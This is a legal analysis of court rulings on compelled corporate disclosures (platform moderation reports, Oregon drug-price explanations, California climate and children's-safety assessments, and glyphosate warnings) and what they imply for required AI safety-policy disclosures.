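Two months later Judge John Cronan dismissed X's suit against the Stop Hiding Hate Act. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, he held that the category reports are commercial speech because a platform's moderation policies are among the terms on which it deals with its users. He agreed that requiring a company to give its opinions about its policies, or its reasons for adopting them, would compel something other than commercial speech. But he found no such requirement in New York's statute, which has platforms report whether their current terms define a category and, if so, how.

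X argued that its policies could not be purely factual because they reflect its discretion. Cronan answered by citing a 2009 decision that upheld calorie counts on restaurant menus. A restaurant decides what to cook, but the number of calories in the dish is still a fact. Similarly, X decides how to define hate speech, but the wording of its definition is a fact about its terms.

X also argued that the reports were controversial because they would provoke public argument. Cronan accepted that people may object to a policy, but he held that nobody can reasonably dispute what the policy says. He reasoned that almost any required disclosure might lead to criticism, so X's argument would exclude nearly all of them from *Zauderer*. The state may hope that better-informed users will choose differently, as long as it leaves the choice to them. This answers part of the concern Smith raised for the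 Ninth Circuit, that a company would face a backlash whatever it reported, even if it reported having no definition.

Under *Zauderer*, Cronan found it enough that the legislature had rationally concluded that moderation policies are hard to find and compare. He treated this as an interest in preventing consumer deception, even though New York had not identified a misleading advertisement. Second Circuit precedent supports him, since that court has said that withholding information that matters to a consumer is presumably equivalent to misleading speech. If other courts agree, limiting *Zauderer* to deception would exclude far fewer disclosure laws. But the Second Circuit has also held that consumer curiosity alone does not justify a disclosure mandate, so a state must still explain why the information matters.

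Cronan did not give X permission to amend its complaint, and an appeal is expected, according to the analysis on Mondaq. No appeal appears to have been made public by early October 2026. The usual deadline is 30 days after judgment, although a motion asking the judge to reconsider can extend it. The disagreement is between an appeals court and one trial judge, whose ruling does not bind other judges, so it is not yet a circuit split.

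### Where the judges disagree

The judges first disagree on whether a company that reports its existing definition of hate speech is stating the terms of its service or giving its opinion about hate speech. Cronan found it decisive that New York asked only for existing policies. California's law had the same feature, but Smith thought the reports still conveyed views on contested subjects.

Whether the reports were commercial speech largely decided both cases. The Ninth Circuit classified them as noncommercial, so *Zauderer* did not apply and the court did not have to decide whether they were factual and uncontroversial. Cronan found the speech commercial before he considered whether it was controversial, and he treated that as a question of whether anyone could dispute the report's accuracy.

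Some of the difference also comes from how the states argued. California did not dispute on appeal that companies had no economic motive for the reports, and it did not try to justify them under strict scrutiny. New York argued from the start that the reports were commercial speech. A stronger defense might not have changed Smith's mind, but the Ninth Circuit's decision is weaker evidence of what a state can prove because California did not contest every point.

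### One entry under both readings

Suppose a platform files this entry under hate speech: "Our terms define hate speech as attacks on people because of their race, religion or sex. From January to June we flagged 40,000 posts under this rule and removed 9,000."

On Cronan's reading, the definition is a fact because anyone can check it against the terms that users accepted. On the Ninth Circuit's reading, the definition reveals what the company considers hateful, so the state would have to satisfy strict scrutiny and would probably lose. But California still requires the platform to post its terms of service, which include the same definition. Smith allowed that the definition may be commercial speech in the terms, so it is odd that copying it into a report would make it political speech. The main difference is that the state chose the report's topic.

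The figures are also facts on Cronan's reading, and the platform can easily supply them because it already uses the label "hate speech". If its terms instead contained only a rule against "targeted abuse", which covers racist insults as well as personal feuds, the platform would have to decide whether that rule is meant to address hate speech, and perhaps which removed posts belong in the category. It could report none because it never labeled any post hate speech, but it would risk a penalty if the state disagreed. Smith's complaint that companies must recast their practices in the state's language is much stronger here, because the platform would have to make a new judgment.

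If the platform added that it exempts satire because political debate needs mockery, both judges would treat that explanation as opinion, but Cronan reads New York's law as not requiring it.

Cronan has the better argument about definitions that a company has already published. The Ninth Circuit's concern carries more weight when a company has to fit its own rules into the state's categories. A legislature could avoid most of this problem by letting companies report under their own headings, although users would find platforms harder to compare.

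### An AI developer's own safety policy

Cronan's reading would more readily cover a duty to publish an AI developer's own safety policy. The developer would be stating what its policy is, and people who think the policy reckless or excessive could still agree on what it says. But Cronan relied on the terms between a platform and its users, and customers do not usually agree to a developer's internal rules for testing models. A state would have to argue that these rules describe the product, for instance because they determine which tests a model must pass before the company sells access to it.

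The Ninth Circuit's reading might allow a law that only requires developers to publish whatever safety policy they have. It is less likely to allow a law that lists dangers and makes developers say how they define and handle each one, because that list would closely resemble AB 587's categories. Federal judges hearing a challenge to California's SB 53, which requires published safety frameworks, would be bound by *X Corp. v. Bonta*.

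Both X cases concerned policies that companies already had, whereas a state may want to make a developer write a safety policy. *Volokh v. James* helps New York on this point, because the hateful conduct law requires networks to have a policy as well as publish it. The Second Circuit was prepared to apply *Zauderer* if networks could choose the policy's content, but it postponed its decision until the state court interpreted the law.

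## Drug prices and climate reports in the Ninth Circuit

After *X Corp. v. Bonta*, companies in the Ninth Circuit could argue that a requirement to report to a state agency should face strict scrutiny unless the report states the terms of a sale. Drug manufacturers used that argument against an Oregon law on drug prices and lost in August 2025. Business groups used it against two California climate-reporting laws and won in part in a preliminary ruling in November 2026.

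### What Oregon makes drug manufacturers report

Oregon's HB 4005, the Prescription Drug Price Transparency Act of 2018, requires a manufacturer to report to the state's Department of Consumer and Business Services when a drug costs at least $100 for a month's supply or a shorter course of treatment and its list price has risen by 10 percent or more in a calendar year. The report must give the drug's price history, sales revenue and profit, the direct costs of making, marketing and distributing it, any research costs paid with public money, the names of generic versions, and the ten highest prices in other countries. It must also state the "factors that contributed to the price increase". The department's original regulation required a narrative explanation of every major factor, financial or not, in the decision to raise the price and by how much.

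The department posts the reports online but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. By May 2020 manufacturers had made 4,865 trade secret claims in 1,112 reports, and by August 2025 the department had not published any item they had claimed as secret.

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the industry's trade association, sued in December 2019 and challenged the duty to explain price increases on free speech grounds. In 2024 the trial judge, Michael Mosman, accepted that the reports were commercial speech but refused to apply *Zauderer*, because manufacturers had to justify their side of a controversy. He applied *Central Hudson* instead and ruled against Oregon, which had offered no data showing that the reports lower prices. He struck down the entire reporting requirement, although PhRMA had argued against only one item in it.

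### Reasons for a price as historical fact

In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), two of the three Ninth Circuit judges reversed that ruling and upheld the whole requirement. Judge Lucy Koh, joined by Judge Jennifer Sung, began with the statement in *X Corp.* that speech can be commercial if it communicates the terms of an actual or potential transaction. Oregon's reports contain economic information about particular drugs for sale, and the legislature wanted buyers, including the state itself, to use it in negotiating discounts. Koh added that this information has no expressive meaning apart from the sale. Hardly anyone would discuss a manufacturer's distribution costs for their own sake, whereas people argue about what counts as hate speech whether or not they use X.

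PhRMA objected that a company's reasons for charging more are opinions. Koh answered that a manufacturer can state the factors it considered "as a matter of historical fact". Oregon's lawyer had told the judges that a bare list such as "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return" would be enough. PhRMA also complained that the reports spread the state's message that manufacturers are responsible for high prices. Koh pointed out that a company may reject that message in the report itself, and that readers know the state chose the headings, just as they know the government chose the categories on a nutrition label.

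Koh did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied, because she thought the law passed the stricter *Central Hudson* test. Oregon had a substantial interest in fair bargaining in a market where sellers know much more than buyers, and its health authority spent more than $1.3 billion on prescription drugs in 2022. Mosman had wanted proof that the reports lower prices, but Koh replied that Oregon had promised only better-informed buyers, and that, as a matter of common sense, publishing price information informs them. A state can therefore reduce what it must prove by claiming less for its law. A coalition supporting Oregon offered figures from Vermont, where the number of drugs with price increases large enough to trigger reporting fell by 79 percent in the four years after a similar law passed in 2016. Koh mentioned the figures only in a footnote, and they do not show that the law caused the fall.

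On tailoring, PhRMA argued only that the law leaves out other businesses in the supply chain. Koh answered that a state may deal with a problem in stages. She also relied on the Supreme Court's suggestion in *Riley* that a state could publish fundraisers' figures itself.

PhRMA also claimed that publishing a trade secret takes a company's property without compensation. All three judges rejected this claim as a facial challenge. Koh reasoned that the department might publish only part of a secret, leaving most of its value intact, or might have an urgent public reason to publish. A manufacturer could still sue over a particular publication, so a state that wins on free speech may have to compensate it for the published secret.

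### A more lenient rule that Koh favored

Koh spent much of her opinion on a broader question that she did not have to answer, whether reports to government should face the same tests as notices to customers. Under *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), a case about mailed advertisements for contraceptives, courts decide what counts as commercial speech partly by asking whether it is an advertisement, refers to a particular product and has an economic motive. A compulsory report to an agency is not an advertisement, and companies write it because the law requires it. Koh warned that if courts applied the questions strictly, even the tax form on which charities publicly report their finances would probably face strict scrutiny.

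She preferred to reserve strict scrutiny for reports that force someone to make a political or ideological statement. Besides *Sindel* and *Full Value*, she cited *Pharmaceutical Care Management Association v. Rowe* (2005), in which two First Circuit judges dismissed a similar challenge to a Maine law. They thought it was a mistake to assume that thousands of routine regulations, such as those requiring accident reports and tax returns, need extensive First Amendment analysis.

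Koh argued that this approach would not have changed the result in *X Corp.* or in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024). The law in *NetChoice* made online businesses assess and report whether their handling of data might harm children. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny because the law required companies to give opinions on what harms children, and it rejected California's argument that requiring a confidential report does not compel speech. That holding weakens the case for using confidential filing to avoid First Amendment limits, at least in the western states. A state there could still argue that *Sindel* covers a confidential report of plain facts, but a confidential assessment of harm would be hard to defend.

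Koh concluded that HB 4005 would survive either way, so whether *X Corp.* leaves room for her approach remains undecided. Her discussion may persuade later judges but is not binding.

### Judge Bea and the pickup truck

Judge Carlos Bea accepted the duties to report prices, sales revenue and time on the market. He dissented over the duties to explain price increases and to provide information on costs, profits and generic versions, which he called pricing strategy. In his view, commercial speech is the kind of thing people would say when proposing a sale. Someone buying a Ford pickup does not expect the dealer to reveal headquarters' forecasts of competitors' prices or tariffs. Bea therefore classified the explanations as noncommercial speech and would have applied strict scrutiny, which Oregon did not claim it could satisfy.

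Koh gave examples of sellers who explain their prices, including restaurants that add a surcharge when eggs become expensive and United Airlines, which told customers why its club membership would cost more. These examples don't fully answer Bea, because sellers volunteer the reasons that make them look good. Koh's better reply is that courts have treated as commercial speech many statements no seller would choose to make, such as health warnings on advertisements for sugary drinks. But Bea fairly complained that Koh never said how closely a statement must relate to a sale.

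While the appeal was pending, Oregon's department changed its regulation to make the narrative explanation voluntary, though the statute still requires manufacturers to report the factors. The full Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case on October 23, 2025, and PhRMA petitioned the Supreme Court (No. 25-1018).

### California's emissions and climate-risk laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both of California's climate disclosure laws on October 7, 2023. SB 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions every year. Independent reviewers must check the figures, which the California Air Resources Board makes public. The law sorts emissions into three categories from a widely used accounting standard. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources that the company owns or directly controls, such as its furnaces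 and trucks. Scope 2 covers emissions from the electricity, steam, heating or cooling that it buys. Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions, including those of its suppliers and customers.

SB 261 requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a report every two years on the financial risks that climate change poses to them. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) gives the court's estimates of how many companies each law covers, about 1,971 for SB 253 and 2,675 for SB 261.

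The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in 2024, arguing that SB 253 and SB 261 compel speech, conflict with the federal Clean Air Act and burden interstate commerce. In August 2025, Judge Otis Wright of the federal trial court in Los Angeles refused to block either law, finding that both regulate commercial speech. The groups appealed and asked for an injunction in the meantime. On November 18, a two-sentence order in the Ninth Circuit's *United States of America Chamber of Commerce v. Randolph* (2025) blocked SB 261 during the appeal and let SB 253 go ahead, without giving reasons. The docket of the Supreme Court's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. Sanchez* (2025) shows that the groups withdrew their application for an injunction there the same day.

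A three-judge panel decided the appeal, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, on November 9, 2026, one day before the first Scope 1 and Scope 2 reports were due. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote for the majority, and Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part. The panel reviewed only Wright's denial of a preliminary injunction, so it decided which free speech claims were likely to succeed and left the final decision on both laws to the trial court.

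### Emissions from a company's own operations

The majority treated Scope 1 and Scope 2 reports as commercial speech. Nguyen wrote that the reports contain "factual information on emissions generated through the reporting entities' own operations" (quoted in WilmerHale, *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026) and bear on investment. She compared them to product warnings, reasoning that high emissions may signal lower returns to an investor. No company has to "attribute culpability, assign moral significance to its emissions" or endorse California's climate policy. SB 253 therefore differs from the conflict minerals label, which Judge Randolph thought made companies confess guilt.

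Like Koh, Nguyen applied intermediate scrutiny and left open whether *Zauderer* would also cover the reports. She accepted two of California's interests as substantial, informing investors and reducing emissions. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the majority found no support in the record for the state's other interest, preventing misleading speech. California had argued that some companies mislead consumers by advertising themselves as green while, for example, lobbying against climate legislation. The judges did not think such conduct was inherently misleading, and the record did not show that companies that talk about climate change routinely mislead people. A state that relies on preventing deception will therefore need evidence about actual statements, not just an industry's general reputation.

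The evidence on emissions was better. The majority credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7 to 8 percent under mandatory Scope 1 and Scope 2 reporting. It also rejected the groups' narrower alternatives of covering only publicly traded companies or having the state estimate emissions itself. Covering only public companies deserved more weight as an alternative than the result suggests. Shareholders in a public company can sell when they learn of a climate risk, but a family-owned business may have no outside investors to inform, so the comparison with product warnings hardly fits such a business. For private companies, California has to rely more on its interest in reducing emissions, though lenders may also use the figures.

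### Emissions of suppliers and customers

The majority reached the opposite result on Scope 3 emissions. It found that these figures concern the scattered conduct of third parties and are therefore "insufficiently tethered to the reporting entity's own operations and capital transactions" to be commercial speech. It applied strict scrutiny, assumed that California's interests were compelling, and found the requirement poorly tailored to them.

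The judges reasoned that a company cannot measure Scope 3 emissions itself and must ask its suppliers and contractors for data or rely on industry averages. They considered neither source accurate enough to justify forcing the company to speak when the state could encourage voluntary reports or publish its own estimates. They also thought that a supplier's emissions have too little bearing on a company's financial prospects to matter to an investor. National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) notes that California had submitted no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

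The ruling on Scope 3 matters more for other reporting laws than the ruling on Scopes 1 and 2, because a Scope 3 total is an estimate in tons, not a political statement. Koh had said that *X Corp.* did not decide which test applies to a report that is neither commercial nor ideological, and under her preferred approach such a report would normally not face strict scrutiny. The *Sanchez* majority applied strict scrutiny to such a report. If that stands, a state in the Ninth Circuit cannot defend a reporting duty just by showing that it requires numbers, and must also connect those numbers to a transaction.

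### Climate forecasts and the alternatives to compelling them

SB 261 failed for a different reason. Companies must predict how future legislation, lawsuits and reputational damage might affect them, and assess how climate change should influence their business plans. Nguyen wrote that the law requires "subjective ideological assessments" and makes companies answer a "speculative and contested policy question". The majority contrasted this with reporting past emissions and held that the risk reports were noncommercial speech.

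Applying strict scrutiny, the majority thought that California could inform investors by offering incentives for voluntary disclosure. It also found no proof that the reports would reduce emissions, a goal the state could pursue by regulating emissions directly. An emissions limit usually costs a company far more than a report does, but under the First Amendment courts consider only which measure burdens speech less. The decision therefore encourages states to choose the heavier regulation. California also cannot easily limit emissions from a factory in Ohio or Vietnam, and emissions limits would not show investors which companies own warehouses on a flood plain. If reporting is voluntary, the companies with the most worrying risks have the least reason to report.

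Supporters of SB 261 dispute the majority's description of the law. The U.C. Berkeley Center for Consumer Law & Economic Justice's *Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2025) argued that the reports are factual and that companies describe their own exposure without having to give an opinion on climate change or climate policy. The legislature had adopted the recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, a framework that businesses designed and many large companies already followed voluntarily.

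That argument works better for some parts of a risk report than for others. A company can say how much flooding cost it last year without taking sides, but predicting what a future legislature will do, and how the company ought to respond, is much closer to politics. Nguyen acknowledged this mixture when she said that SB 261 demands the ideological assessments "among other information". The majority nevertheless found the whole law likely unconstitutional, so a legislature that wants to keep the factual parts would be safer putting them in a separate provision.

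### Judge Bennett's dissent and the remaining steps

Bennett would have blocked all of SB 253. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), he reasoned that a company's emissions report does not become commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful. The Chamber similarly warned at oral argument in January 2026 that if investor interest were enough, the government could require almost any corporate speech. Investors also care about a chief executive's health and the directors' politics. The majority responded that a report must also be factual and concern the company's own operations. That requirement excludes the directors' politics but probably little that a company could measure about itself.

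The panel sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether the Scope 3 requirement is severable, meaning whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without it. If not, the Scope 1 and Scope 2 duties could fall too, even though the panel found them likely constitutional. That outcome seems improbable because SB 253 has a clause that preserves its valid provisions if a court strikes down others, and its first reports covered only Scopes 1 and 2, with Scope 3 reporting set to begin in 2027. In *Stolfi*, Koh had also described invalidating only part of a state law as the normal course.

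Either side had until November 23, 2026, unless the court extended the deadline, to ask the panel or the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. The Dispute Index's timeline, last updated that day, lists no petition, and the latest entry on the Climate Litigation Database's page for *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez* is the November 9 ruling. A petition filed on the last day might not have appeared yet. WilmerHale expected further review because the panel was divided.

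### Where the line between facts and judgments runs

The two decisions suggest that, in the Ninth Circuit, a state may require a company to report facts about its own past operations if they bear on a sale or an investment. The state will probably have to satisfy strict scrutiny if it requires the company to report on third parties' conduct or to give forecasts or judgments on a contested issue. Mondaq's *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* reported that the judges in *Sanchez* seemed interested in separating standardized metrics from narrative reporting. That simpler test would not explain the results, because Oregon's price explanations survived although manufacturers write them in words, and the Scope 3 requirement failed although companies calculate those figures by a published standard.

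"Own operations" is also a loose term. Suppose a furniture company burns gas in its factory and emits 10,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide, which it reports under Scope 1. It buys 100 million kilowatt-hours of electricity from a grid that emits 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, so it reports 40,000 tons under Scope 2. It also buys 50,000 tons of steel, which emits an average of two tons of carbon dioxide per ton to make, so it reports 100,000 tons under Scope 3. The company owns neither the power plant nor the steel mill, and it calculates both figures by multiplying a purchase by an average. The court's distinction makes more sense for the rest of Scope 3, which includes emissions from deliveries and from customers' use and disposal of the products. But purchased steel is about as closely tied to the factory's operations as purchased electricity, and a law that required Scope 3 reporting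 only for a company's main materials might have a better chance in court.

Required disclosures can sometimes also cover facts about third parties. Oregon makes a manufacturer name generic versions of its drug, which other companies make and sell. Koh treated that item as commercial speech because a buyer would use it to choose between products. Similarly, the meat labels that the D.C. Circuit upheld in 2014 can describe what happened to an animal before the company selling the meat owned it. The court seems to have objected to Scope 3 less because the facts were about third parties than because it saw little connection between those facts and any decision an investor would make.

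Oregon's requirement that manufacturers explain price increases is the hardest test of the rule. The explanation concerns the manufacturer's own past decision, which sets the price a buyer pays. But the manufacturer can't fully document its reasons. Suppose it raises a drug's price from $200 to $224 and lists ingredient costs, research spending and investors' returns as the main factors. It can show from invoices that ingredients cost $6 more. It can't show how much of the other $18 came from research and how much from the desire for profit, because the executives who approved the increase may have had different motives. Deciding which factors were "major" therefore takes judgment.

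The duty still fits the rule if the test is whether someone could check the statement against a record, not whether the company measured anything. Emails and board minutes would show whether research spending came up when the executives set the price. No record could yet show whether a company is right about the climate legislation it expects in 2035. The Fifth Circuit's ruling on share buybacks supports this reading because it treated a company's reasons for a past transaction as factual. Bea's dissent shows that judges can see the same explanation as opinion. Oregon's lawyer accepted a bare list, which made the majority's position easier to defend than a long narrative would have.

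Small changes to Oregon's statute could make it vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. Requiring manufacturers to say whether a price increase was fair would compel a judgment on a contested question, and requiring them to report next year's price and the likely effect on patients would compel forecasts. A duty to report how much wholesalers and pharmacies add to the price would resemble Scope 3 emissions reporting, although its connection to a sale would be much clearer.

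A harder case is a law that requires a company to disclose forecasts it has already made. If a board received an internal study predicting that floods would close two warehouses by 2035, the study's existence and contents are historical facts, even though it concerns the future. Koh's reasoning would support a duty to report it. Judge Smith's reasoning in *X Corp.* points the other way, because he was unimpressed by California's argument that platforms only had to disclose policies they already had. Neither *Stolfi* nor *Sanchez* resolves that conflict, which also affects AI laws that make developers publish their existing risk assessments.

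## Whether compelled judgments about risk deserve strict scrutiny

To assess the danger of its own product, a company has to decide what counts as harm, how likely the harm is and how much of it people should accept. Business groups and free speech advocates argue that a law requiring this assessment compels opinion, so courts should apply strict scrutiny. The Ninth Circuit accepted much of that argument in NetChoice v. Bonta (2024), a case about a California law on children's use of the internet. But the court relied partly on the law's requirement that companies assess and reduce children's exposure to harmful content, and most safety rules have no such requirement.

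### An assessment of harm to children online

California's legislature passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act unanimously in 2022. The act covers businesses whose online services people under 18 are likely to use. Before offering a new service, a business had to write a Data Protection Impact Assessment, a report on the risks that its data practices posed to children. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute pointed out that this title suggests a report about safeguarding data. Most of the statute's eight questions, however, concerned what children might encounter, including whether the design could expose them to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content". Two others concerned features that prolong use and the collection of sensitive personal information.

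The business then had to make a timed plan to reduce or eliminate the risks before any child used the service. The attorney general could demand copies of the reports, which stayed confidential. Penalties were up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued in December 2022, and Judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked the whole act in September 2023. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), a Ninth Circuit panel kept the block on the assessment and mitigation duties and lifted most of the rest. Judge Milan Smith, who also wrote the opinion in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, gave two reasons for applying strict scrutiny.

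One reason was that the assessment compelled opinions on a controversial subject. California's lawyer suggested that a company could estimate children's exposure to harmful material without saying which material is harmful. Smith answered with the state's own example, a student who researches eating disorders for school and then sees more posts on the subject because the service has profiled her. To say whether those posts are a risk, the company must decide what sort of writing about eating disorders harms children.

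Smith's other reason was that the company had to act on its opinion. A plan to reduce the risk could mean keeping the material away from children, so he concluded that California had turned companies into "censors for the State". A state may protect children from harm, but it has no general power to choose the ideas they are exposed to. By leaving the choice to companies, California could get a result it could not order directly. Smith compared the act to a Dallas rule that made cinema owners tell the city whether their films were suitable for children. The Supreme Court had reviewed that rule under the First Amendment in 1968.

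The act failed strict scrutiny because it was not narrowly tailored. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had told the court that material that could distress a child includes mental health forums, reporting on school shootings and teenagers' own posts about a death in the family. Smith thought the state could instead encourage companies to offer voluntary filters, teach parents to use them and enforce existing criminal laws. He accepted that confidentiality reduced the burden on companies, but noted it also kept the reports from informing the public.

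The Institute for Law, Innovation & Technology, a research group, warned that the ruling would endanger the similar assessments that other privacy laws require. Smith disagreed, writing that a duty to measure and disclose "certain types of risks" might be acceptable, and that the problem here was that the risk to be assessed was children's exposure to speech the state disfavored. He also left open whether a shorter assessment, limited to features that prolong use or to sensitive data, would survive. The censorship objection therefore does not apply to an assessment of, say, a factory's fire risk, but the objection to compelled opinion might. The Ninth Circuit's November 2026 ruling on SB 261, California's climate-risk law, applied strict scrutiny although the law did not require anyone to suppress speech.

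### What has happened since 2024

Freeman blocked the entire act again in March 2025. She reasoned that the definition of a service children are likely to use depends on the service's content, so every provision was subject to strict scrutiny. On March 12, 2026, in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, the same three Ninth Circuit judges lifted most of that order because NetChoice had not documented the full range of businesses and activities that the act covers, as *Moody* requires of anyone who challenges a law on its face. The judges kept the block on the act's limits on using children's data and on "dark patterns" (interfaces that manipulate users) because the wording was too vague. They sent the case back to Freeman.

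California did not contest the block on the assessment duty in that appeal, so the duty remains blocked, though there is no final judgment. In CNA's *US appeals court voids much of injunction against California children's online safety*, Attorney General Rob Bonta called the 2026 ruling a "critical win", while a NetChoice lawyer promised to make the full showing the judges wanted.

NetChoice did not need to make that showing against the assessment duty in 2024. Every covered business had to ask the same question about harmful content, so if the requirement was unconstitutional for one, it was unconstitutional for all. For the same reason, other compelled judgments are easier to challenge on their face than most disclosure duties.

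Supporters of child safety laws see a chance to try again. Tech Policy Press' *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* treats the 2026 ruling and a 2025 decision upholding another California law as possible guidance for legislators. The ACLU (2024) welcomed the original decision but read it as confirming that privacy rules unrelated to content are often constitutional.

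### Cancer warnings and a cell-phone notice

Scientists can also dispute risks unrelated to speech. Under Proposition 65, which California voters adopted in 1986, businesses must warn people before exposing them to a chemical "known to the state to cause cancer". The state must list any substance that the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) identifies as a carcinogen. In 2015 an IARC working group classified glyphosate, the main active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, as "probably carcinogenic to humans", based on limited evidence from people and sufficient evidence from animals.

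The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and regulators in the European Union, Canada, Japan and elsewhere thought glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer. California's health hazard office had twice reached a similar conclusion about glyphosate in drinking water. They disagreed with the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) partly because IARC looks for hazards, meaning substances that could cause cancer at some level of exposure. Risk is the likelihood of cancer at the exposure people actually experience, and no regulator had found that glyphosate posed a cancer risk.

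Farm groups and Monsanto, which made Roundup, sued in 2017 over California's Proposition 65 warning for glyphosate. The law excuses a business from the warning if it can prove that an exposure poses no significant risk, but private citizens can bring enforcement suits, so a company that relied on the exception might have to prove this repeatedly. California proposed four replacements for its standard warning. The last dropped the word "known" and stated that IARC had classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, that the EPA had found it unlikely to be, and that other authorities had made similar determinations.

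In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), a Ninth Circuit panel rejected every version of California's glyphosate warning by a 2–1 vote. Judge Consuelo Callahan accepted that each sentence of the last version might be true, but she thought a reader would conclude that glyphosate is unsafe. That version also mentioned "potential risk," although IARC had found only a hazard. The majority held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the warning still favored one side of an unresolved scientific debate. It held that the warning also failed *Central Hudson*, because warning about a risk that no regulator had confirmed did not directly advance public health, and California could publish its view on its own website.

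Judge Mary Schroeder, dissenting, considered the warning's five sentences accurate and said they disclosed the disagreement that troubled the majority. She noted that the Ninth Circuit had set aside the EPA's finding on glyphosate in 2022 for lack of substantial evidence, and that manufacturers of hazardous products have paid for studies to create doubt about the danger. Callahan conceded that this worry might have some validity but saw no sign that anyone had manufactured the glyphosate dispute. Schroeder is right that reporting a disagreement is different from taking a side. But a shopper who read a full account of the balance of opinion would learn that nearly every regulator disagrees with IARC, which leaves little reason to print a warning.

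The same court had approved a health notice in *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019). Berkeley required cell-phone shops to tell buyers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radio-frequency radiation than federal guidelines allow. Federal rules already required manufacturers to put such information in their manuals. The majority checked the notice sentence by sentence, found it accurate, applied *Zauderer* and let the city enforce it. Judge Michelle Friedland, dissenting in part, thought the notice as a whole implied that carrying a phone was unsafe. She warned that people stop believing warnings when they see too many about minor risks.

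Callahan read the glyphosate warning much as Friedland, dissenting, had read Berkeley's cell phone notice, and Schroeder accused her of adopting that dissent. Callahan said the cases differed because Berkeley had restated an undisputed federal requirement, while California wanted companies to state a disputed scientific finding. An earlier San Francisco case fits her distinction. The city made sellers hand out a fact sheet that included the World Health Organization's classification of cell phone radiation as a possible carcinogen, and the Ninth Circuit found the sheet misleading and controversial in 2012.

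The courts applied intermediate scrutiny to the glyphosate warnings, which they treated as commercial speech because the warnings addressed customers. They applied a stricter test to the children's assessments, even though the assessments were confidential and the warning law required a disputed opinion about cancer on every bottle.

### The argument for strict scrutiny, and the replies

Several advocates want strict scrutiny or something close to it. FIRE, a free speech group whose lawyer argued NetChoice's 2024 appeal, opposes compelled disclosure by AI developers. The Washington Legal Foundation, a public-interest law firm that promotes free enterprise, filed a brief against SB 261 in 2025. Their objections and the reasoning in the court decisions together form a five-part argument.

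1. A judgment about risk is an opinion. Two competent engineers with the same test results can disagree about whether a product is safe enough, because they weigh unlikely disasters differently. Smith called the children's assessments "highly subjective". If officials may not prescribe opinions, they should have to meet the hardest test before they make a company form one and write it down.

The reply is that people can check many risk estimates. Proposition 65 treats an exposure as insignificant if the calculated lifetime risk of cancer from it is no more than one in 100,000. A business may bring its own experts to prove the figure, and other experts can examine the dose, the data and the arithmetic. An insurer that predicts how many houses will burn next year will find out whether it was right. The reply is much weaker for a disaster that has never happened, because nobody can compare the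 estimate with a record of past events.

2. The state picks the framing. A company that writes its own report still answers questions that the legislature chose. The Washington Legal Foundation complained that SB 261 made companies accept the heading "climate-related risk", which came with more than 40 assumed consequences of climate change. A company that could not supply everything had to explain the gap and describe how it would fill it. Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code*, makes a similar complaint about the children's law. He thinks it only nominally protected privacy while advancing censorship.

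A company that chooses its own method and definitions does not adopt the state's view, and it can report that the risk is negligible. But this argument did not save the children's law. California let companies decide what was harmful, and Smith counted that against the law. A legislature can therefore write the answer itself, as California did for glyphosate, or leave it to the company, and it faces a different objection in each case. The objection is more serious when the legislature writes the answer, because the company then has to state the government's opinion. An open question only stops the company from staying silent, and in *Zauderer* the Supreme Court gave little weight to a seller's wish to stay silent about its own service. The duty to explain gaps is harder to defend, since it pushes a company to change its management so that it has something to report.

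3. The company must speak against itself. FIRE warns that some AI bills would make developers and users "government mouthpieces" for views they may not hold (FIRE's *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026)). Calvert (2026), in *The Right Not to Speak*, an AEI commentary, attacks laws that make social media platforms display "subjective government warnings" about the supposed dangers of using them. California passed such a law in 2025, covering young users. NetChoice has asked a federal court to strike it down (Grande (2026), in *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*) and has brought a similar challenge in New York (Berg (2026), in *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*).

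Courts have not treated self-criticism alone as enough for strict scrutiny. Schroeder observed that every warning about a product's dangers conflicts with the maker's wish to sell more of it. Callahan answered in a footnote that hurting the plaintiffs' business did not by itself make the glyphosate warning controversial, and she relied on most authorities' agreement with the plaintiffs. Sokhansanj and Arnold nevertheless suspect that judges are quietly distinguishing disclosures that make a product look harmful from those that explain how it works.

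A Colorado law comes close to the line between fact and judgment. It lets platforms either inform minors about social media's effect on the developing brain or regularly notify them how long they have been online and whether they are using the service during normal sleeping hours. A trial court blocked the law. *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado Amid Challenge*, from the California Attorney General's Office, describes a brief in which 18 attorneys general ask the Tenth Circuit to reverse that order and call the messages "fact-based notices". That description is easier to accept for the time notice than for the message about the brain.

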